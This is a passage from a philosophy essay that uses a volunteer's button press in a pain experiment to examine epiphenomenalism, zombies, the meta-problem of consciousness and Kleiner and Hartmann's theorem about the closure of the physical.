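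This is a strong argument against a new particle of consciousness. It is weaker against the view that the ordinary laws hold for a few particles in a collider but not for the billions of billions in a living brain. Nobody has checked whether individual atoms in a working brain follow those laws. But brains are made of the same kinds of atoms as everything else, and physicists have found no complicated object in which atoms stop following them.

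Quantum mechanics often gives only the chances of an event, and the neuroscientist John Eccles suggested that the mind could influence such events at the junctions between neurons without adding energy. Elitzur replies that a random influence would be useless, while a systematic one would use energy and break the laws of thermodynamics. Even if he is wrong about the energy, a systematic influence should show up in the statistics. If an event in a neuron has a 50 per cent chance according to physics, but happens 90 times out of 100 when the volunteer is in pain, a physicist could discover the discrepancy.

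Good evidence therefore supports closure but does not prove it. Those who deny closure must suppose that matter behaves differently in brains, and so far their main reason is that they want experiences to have effects.

### The detection dilemma

The button press presents a defender of step 7 with a dilemma:

1. Either the pain helped to cause the press or it did not.
2. If it did, the pain has physical effects, and instruments could in principle trace them.
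3. If it did not, the volunteer would have pressed the button without the pain, as long as her brain had been doing the same things.
4. So either instruments can detect the pain, or her report does not depend on it.

In the first case, what an instrument would find depends on what pain is. If pain is a brain process, suitable electrodes will pick it up. If pain is not physical but acts on the brain, some neurons should fire when physical causes alone would have left them silent. C. S. Lewis's view of reason implied the same kind of departure from physics. Either way, step 5 would be false.

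In the second case, the condition about her brain matters because epiphenomenalists agree that if the plate had stayed cool, the volunteer would have felt no pain and would not have pressed the button. On their view, the pain and the press both depend on the same brain process, but they deny that the pain contributes anything to the press. Saying that the pain and the brain process were each enough to cause the press doesn't help either, because she would still have pressed the button without the pain.

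### A twin who feels nothing

To separate the pain from the brain process, philosophers imagine zombies, such as zombie Mary, who are physical duplicates of people but have no experiences. The volunteer's zombie twin presses the button at the same moment and says "ouch" in the same voice, but feels no pain. Chalmers's *The Content and Epistemology of Phenomenal Belief* contrasts zombies with "inverted" beings, who are also physical duplicates of us but have different experiences, so that grass might look to them as tomatoes look to us.

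Elitzur illustrates the difference by imagining someone who is offered a million dollars to lose all their experiences forever while behaving exactly as before, so that nobody would notice. The person says this would be "nothing short of death".

Chalmers claims that the idea of a zombie contains no contradiction, though hardly anyone thinks zombies exist. If he is right, a complete physical description of the world leaves open whether anyone in it is conscious, and physicalism is false. The writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Zombies! Zombies?*, replies that failing to notice a contradiction does not mean there isn't one. Someone who checks 3, 5 and 7 may see nothing wrong with the claim that all odd numbers above 1 are prime, but 9 refutes it. An identity theorist can compare imagining pain-free copies of us to imagining the professor of anatomy hiccuping while the dean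 does not, which is easy for someone who doesn't know that they are the same man.

Even if zombies are possible, experiences may have effects in our world. If a non-physical pain makes a neuron fire, one can imagine another world in which the neuron fires at the same moment for no reason. Chalmers accepts that zombies are possible without accepting epiphenomenalism. But anyone who thinks that pain is not physical in any sense, and that physical causes are enough to produce everything people do, must conclude that pain does nothing.

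### The paradox of phenomenal judgment

In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers noticed that his zombie twin, a physical duplicate of him without consciousness, would have written the same book. The twin would also say that he loves deep greens and purples. Consciousness can't explain why the twin says these things, and since the same physical processes occur in Chalmers, it seems that consciousness doesn't explain what Chalmers says either. Chalmers called this the paradox of phenomenal judgment. A phenomenal judgment is a judgment about one's own experience.

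Yetter-Chappell (2022), in *Dualism all the way down*, sets out the objection to epiphenomenalism that follows. Applied to the volunteer, it goes roughly like this:

1. If epiphenomenalism is true, the volunteer could have a zombie twin.
2. The same brain processes lead both of them to say "I am in pain" and press the button.
3. So the twin has the same belief as the volunteer, formed in the same way.
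4. The twin's belief is false, and she has no justification for it.
5. If she has no justification, the volunteer has none either, because she formed her belief in the same way.
6. But the volunteer clearly is justified in believing that she is in pain.
7. So epiphenomenalism is false.

Chalmers has two replies. He first rejected premise 5, arguing that people are directly acquainted with their experiences. The volunteer's belief that there is a fire outside depends on light from the fire, so a good enough film could fool her. But she is aware of her own pain directly, without relying on anything like the light. According to Chalmers, "having the experiences" justifies beliefs like her belief that she is in pain, and the twin has no experiences to justify hers.

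He later also rejected premise 3. On this view, the volunteer's belief partly consists of the pain itself, so the twin cannot share that belief. Papineau's phenomenal concepts similarly contain the experiences they refer to.

Bayne argues in *Chalmers on the justification of phenomenal judgments* that acquaintance cannot make these judgments as certain as Chalmers wants. That may not matter much here, since a detector does not have to be infallible. Robert Kirk's objection is more damaging. Suppose the brain processes that produce the volunteer's pain also produce tiny electrical currents that follow exactly the same pattern but have no effect on anything. She would not know they existed. If her pain has no effects either, Kirk asks, how does she know about it?

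Yetter-Chappell answers that the pain, unlike the currents, is part of the volunteer. She thinks people who find epiphenomenalism absurd tend to picture a person as a brain with some useless experiences attached. In her view, dualists should instead say that experiences, along with beliefs and everything else in the mind, at least partly make up the person. When the volunteer notices her pain, the pain is part of the noticing, so it doesn't have to cause the noticing. A current could easily exist without anyone feeling it, but a pain could not.

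This is a consistent account of how the volunteer could know that she is in pain. But if her noticing consists of experiences, and experiences have no effects, then her noticing did not make her press the button. Yetter-Chappell accepts this sort of consequence. She says that if epiphenomenalism is true, the truth of dualism is not what makes her a dualist.

### Two black boxes

Yudkowsky thinks the position fails here. He imagines that aliens leave a black box in your living room. You poke it and ask it questions, and nothing happens, so you decide that it has no effects. But you can see the box, so it must affect light, and you can feel its weight. The aliens have also left a second box that really has no effects, and you have no idea it is there.

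People talk about consciousness, just as they talk about the first box. Someone who attends to her own awareness and says "I am aware that I am aware" seems to say it because of what she has just noticed. Yudkowsky grants that a philosopher can find clever reasons to deny this, but says that once people see what they would have to deny, the zombie seems harder to imagine.

He also replies to Chalmers's appeal to acquaintance. Even if an inner Chalmers is acquainted with his experiences and has every right to believe in them, an "outer" Chalmers made of neurons and muscles typed the book. This outer Chalmers would have typed the same words if there had been no experiences, so if the words are true, they are true by luck.

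The luck is easier to see in the volunteer's case. According to an epiphenomenalist, laws of nature connect her brain processes with her experiences, and those laws could have been different. Under different laws, heating the plate might have given her intense pleasure, but she would still have winced, begged the researcher to stop and pressed the button marked "pain". Natural selection could not have prevented this, because it works on what animals do. The blogger Dynomight (2024) argues similarly in *Consciousness will slip through our fingers* that if consciousness can't do anything, there is no evolutionary reason for us to say that we have it.

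An epiphenomenalist can answer that the actual laws reliably match pains with reports of pain. All knowledge depends on some law holding. But when someone sees a fire, the law that connects the fire with her belief also explains why she has the belief. If epiphenomenalism is true, the volunteer's brain would have produced the same report whatever the laws about experience were. Yudkowsky points out that physicalists and interactionists avoid this coincidence between pains and reports, because they hold that people talk about consciousness partly because they have it. That is a good reason to prefer either view to epiphenomenalism, though it does not show that epiphenomenalism contradicts itself.

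Elitzur tries to show that experiences affect what people say. He calls the zombie copy of Chalmers "Charmless" and asks both whether they could have a physical twin without experiences. Chalmers says yes. Elitzur thinks Charmless would have to say no, because he has only perception in the physical sense, and by the laws of physics any copy of him would perceive things too. The two are therefore puzzled by different things, and a physical explanation of Charmless's puzzlement does not explain Chalmers's. Elitzur concludes that people are baffled by experiences because they have them, so experiences affect what people say. As a physicist, he dislikes this conclusion because it means that some conservation laws may be wrong.

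But as the philosophy blog Conscious Entities (2009) notes in discussing Elitzur, zombies obey the same physical laws as we do, so they must make the same sounds. If Chalmers says yes, so does his zombie copy, Charmless. Elitzur can reply that he defines a zombie by how its body works and leaves open what it will say. But if physical causes are enough to produce Chalmers's answer, they are enough to produce the same answer in Charmless. Elitzur can avoid this conclusion only by assuming that experiences affect what people say, which is what he set out to prove.

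### Why people say they are conscious

Elitzur has a stronger argument when he says that physicalists must explain why people think pain differs from any brain process. If that belief is a mistake, something in the brain must cause it, and neuroscientists should be able to find the cause. *The Meta-Problem of Consciousness* (Chalmers 2018) turns a similar demand into a research programme for physicalists and non-physicalists alike. The hard problem of consciousness is to explain why brain processes come with experience. The meta-problem is to explain why people *think* there is a hard problem, and say things like "I can't see how pain could be physical".

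Speech is behaviour, so even a dualist can expect a physical explanation of what people say. Chalmers sketched one in 1996. He described a robot that can tell colours apart but has no access to how it does this. Asked how it knows that a tricycle is red, it can only answer that the tricycle looks red. It might start to wonder why red looks one way and blue another, although engineers could see that the two colours just put it into different states. Luke Muehlhauser and Buck Shlegeris have built a program that produces some statements of this kind. Chalmers notes that the program is so simple that most people would deny it is conscious.

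Sketches like this can leave even sympathetic readers unsure. Astral Codex Ten's *P-Zombies Would Report Qualia* imagines a zombie whose mind receives colours as a grid, in which each point comes with a sudden, unanalysable sense of being the right colour. The zombie would describe this much as we describe seeing red. The author can't say what the zombie would still lack, but doesn't think this settles the matter.

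An illusionist can use the meta-problem to argue as follows:

1. There is a correct explanation of our beliefs about consciousness that is independent of consciousness.
2. If so, those beliefs are not justified.
3. So our beliefs about consciousness are not justified.

People use arguments of this form against belief in God, by explaining why people would believe in God whether or not God exists. Chalmers replies that a lot depends on what "independent" means. A physicist could explain why I believe there is a table in front of me by describing particles, light and neurons, without mentioning a table. My belief is still justified, because the particles make up the table. An explanation casts doubt on a belief only if the thing believed in neither causes the belief nor is part of what causes it.

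So the argument fails if pain is one of the brain processes that lead the volunteer to say she is in pain. It also fails if pain underlies those processes and gives them their causal powers, as Russellian monists think. Chalmers now considers this general approach the most promising for both physicalists and dualists. But he admits some discomfort, because the structure of the brain processes seems to explain what people say whether or not consciousness underlies them. Frankish (2019), in *The meta-problem is the problem of consciousness*, asks what could still justify our confidence in consciousness once someone has explained away all our intuitions about it. He thinks any answer would require extravagant metaphysics, and that it is simpler to treat the meta-problem as the only problem.

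The meta-problem also provides a test for theories of consciousness. If some mechanism is the basis of consciousness, it would be strange for that mechanism to have little to do with what people say about consciousness. Chalmers points out that integrated information theory has trouble with this test, because it implies that a computer simulation could behave exactly like a conscious person and make the same reports while having no integrated information. Integrated information would then seem to play no essential part in producing the reports. Workspace theories do better, since it is plausible that people can report only information that the brain has broadcast widely. But they still have to explain why people find the broadcast information so puzzling.

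White (2020), in *The Hard Problem Isn't Getting Any Easier*, doubts that a solution to the meta-problem would help much with the hard problem. One reason to agree is that dualists, identity theorists and illusionists could all accept the same mechanism as the solution. The mechanism would still raise different problems for each view. If it had nothing to do with pain, for instance, it would be hard to believe that people's talk about pain is evidence of pain.

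### A theorem about stored data

Kleiner and Hartmann (2021), in *The Closure of the Physical, Consciousness and Scientific Practice*, argue that closure makes experiments on consciousness pointless. They start by noting that researchers have to store their results. When the volunteer presses the button, a computer might record the press by magnetising tiny regions of a hard disk in one direction or the other. Two disks with the same magnetisation hold the same data, so physical events determine the data. The same is true of ink on paper and the sound waves in a spoken answer.

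They then introduce four pieces of notation:

- *P* is the set of descriptions of all the physical events that natural science explains, predicts or otherwise determines, now or in future.
- *P*(T) is the set of descriptions of the physical events that a theory of consciousness T says occur.
- *d* is a function that takes a set of physical events and gives the results that an experiment could have stored if those events occurred.
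- *O*(T) is the set of results that could occur in the experiment if T is true, so *O*(T) = *d*(*P*(T)).

A theory obeys closure if it leaves natural science's account of physical events unchanged. In symbols, there is a one-to-one function ι (iota) from *P*(T) into *P*, which matches each event in the theory with a description of the same event in natural science. For example, ι might match "the pain centre becomes active" with a long description of the same event in terms of ions crossing membranes.

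The proof takes any two theories, T₁ and T₂, that obey closure:

1. Describing the same events in other words does not change what is on the disk. So *d*(*P*(T₁)) = *d*(ι(*P*(T₁))).
2. T₁ must include the events in the disk itself, or it would have nothing to say about the experiment. Adding descriptions of events elsewhere does not change what is on the disk. So *d*(ι(*P*(T₁))) = *d*(*P*).
3. It follows that *O*(T₁) = *d*(*P*).
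4. By the same reasoning, *O*(T₂) = *d*(*P*).
5. So *O*(T₁) = *O*(T₂), and the experiment cannot distinguish between the theories.

Since this holds for any experiment and any two such theories, Kleiner and Hartmann conclude that closure is unscientific. They apply this argument to workspace theory, integrated information theory, identity theory and illusionism, among others.

The steps follow from the definitions, but the definition of closure is odd. Suppose one researcher thinks pain goes with process A in the brain and predicts that A will occur whenever the volunteer presses the button. Another makes the same prediction about process B. Both accept that physics governs everything in the volunteer's brain. If A occurs at other times instead, the first theory describes physical events that never happen. Those events have no match in *P*, so the theory violates closure by Kleiner and Hartmann's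 definition, even though the researcher only made a mistake about the brain. Two doctors who accept the same laws of physics can likewise disagree about which bacterium is causing a fever, and a blood test can show which of them is right.

Kleiner and Hartmann allow that theories may be wrong about physical events and that experiments may reveal this. But much of the research consists of finding this out. The Cogitate experiment, for example, tested predictions about what particular areas of the brain would do, and some failed. An earlier definition, in Kleiner's *Mathematical Models of Consciousness* (2019), is closer to what most people mean by closure. The physical is closed, on this definition, if a model of consciousness allows exactly the same physical histories as the physical theory it is based on. Researchers whose theories pass this test can still disagree about which of those histories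 is the actual one.

The theorem does apply to theories that agree about every physical event. Suppose the volunteer presses the button in 40 of 100 trials. Process A occurs in only those 40, while process B occurs in those 40 and 30 others. Both sides now accept all these facts, but the first holds that pain goes with A and the second that it goes with B. If the second side is right, the volunteer was also in pain in the 30 other trials, even though she did not press the button and later told the researcher that nothing had hurt.

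| Trials | Button | Process A | Process B | Pain, if it goes with A | Pain, if it goes with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Pressed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 | Not pressed | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 30 | Not pressed | No | No | No | No |

The second theory is consistent with everything on the disk, but its supporters must also explain why the volunteer missed or forgot nearly half of her pains. Without independent evidence for that explanation, it is reasonable to prefer the first theory because it is simpler. Scientists often have to choose between theories in this way. For example, geologists cannot use any fossil to refute the claim that all fossils came into existence last Thursday, already looking old, but they continue their work anyway.

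Kleiner and Hartmann deny that temperature raises the same difficulty, because different theories of temperature imply different statistics for the particles. Theories of pain also imply different statistics for the brain, until researchers have found out when each process occurs. The theorem shows only that data cannot settle whether there is any experience there at all, or whether the experience is identical with the process or only accompanies it. Simplicity may help with these questions too, though people who disagree about consciousness tend to disagree about what is simple.

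The theorem would not help a defender of step 7 even if it were as powerful as Kleiner and Hartmann think. They want researchers to abandon closure and say how consciousness determines people's reports. If consciousness does that, it affects the button and the hard disk, and instruments can detect the effect.

### Five accounts of one button press

The main theories of consciousness explain the volunteer's press differently, and each requires giving up or weakening part of steps 5 to 7. Step 5 is that no instrument can register consciousness, step 6 is that each of us detects it in our own case, and step 7 is that nobody can detect it in any other way.

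| Position | What caused the press | Steps 5 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Interactionism | A non-physical pain, together with physical causes | Keeps 6, gives up 5 and 7 |
| Epiphenomenalism | A brain process that also caused the pain | Keeps 6 if detection needs no effects, keeps 5 and 7 only for direct detection |
| Identity theory | The pain, which is a brain process | Keeps 6, gives up 5 and 7 |
| Russellian monism | A brain process whose inner nature includes the pain | Keeps 6, gives up 5 and 7 as stated |
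| Illusionism | A brain process that wrongly represents itself as having a felt quality | Gives up 6 and 7, keeps 5 only because there is nothing to register |

Interactionists give the most natural account of why the volunteer pressed the button, which is that the pain made her do it. But they then have to say where in the brain physical causes are not enough to explain what happens. Charles Sherrington and many others looked for such a place and found none, and Schrödinger thought Sherrington's search was misguided from the start. Anyone who found one would also have built an instrument that is impossible according to step 5.

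Identity theorists can say almost the same thing about the press without giving up closure. In his reply to Chalmers on the meta-problem, Papineau remarks that fire gives rise to smoke, but H₂O does not give rise to water, because it *is* water. If pain is a brain process in the same way, it is not a second cause alongside that process. Asking what the pain added to the brain process would be like asking what the water added to the H₂O when it put out a fire. Critics reply that the process might have caused the press because of its electrical properties and not because it hurt. The identity theorist has to say that hurting is itself one of the physical properties that made the process cause the press, which people find hard to believe.

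Russellian monists think that the pain is part of what some links in the chain are like in themselves, so it affects both the button and the researcher's equipment. A weakness of this view is that something else might have played the same role, and then the volunteer would have pressed the button without feeling anything. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch suggests that only experiences can play some roles. Perhaps only something that hurts could make a creature avoid things in quite the way pain does. If so, it is no accident that people who say they are in pain are in pain, but nobody has shown that pain is irreplaceable in this way.

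On the illusionist account, the volunteer pressed because her brain registered the heat, represented its own state as having an awful felt quality, and moved her finger. Instruments could in principle track each of these steps. The difficulty for illusionists is persuading her, while she still feels the heat, that nothing has the quality she is complaining about.

Epiphenomenalism comes closest to what the omission argument requires. On this view, the pain has no effect on any instrument, and only the volunteer is acquainted with it. But the researcher can still use the button press as evidence of pain if the same brain process reliably causes both. And if the pain made no difference to the button press, then experiences also made no difference to what anyone wrote when stating step 6, and they would have written that each of us detects consciousness in our own case even if none of us did.
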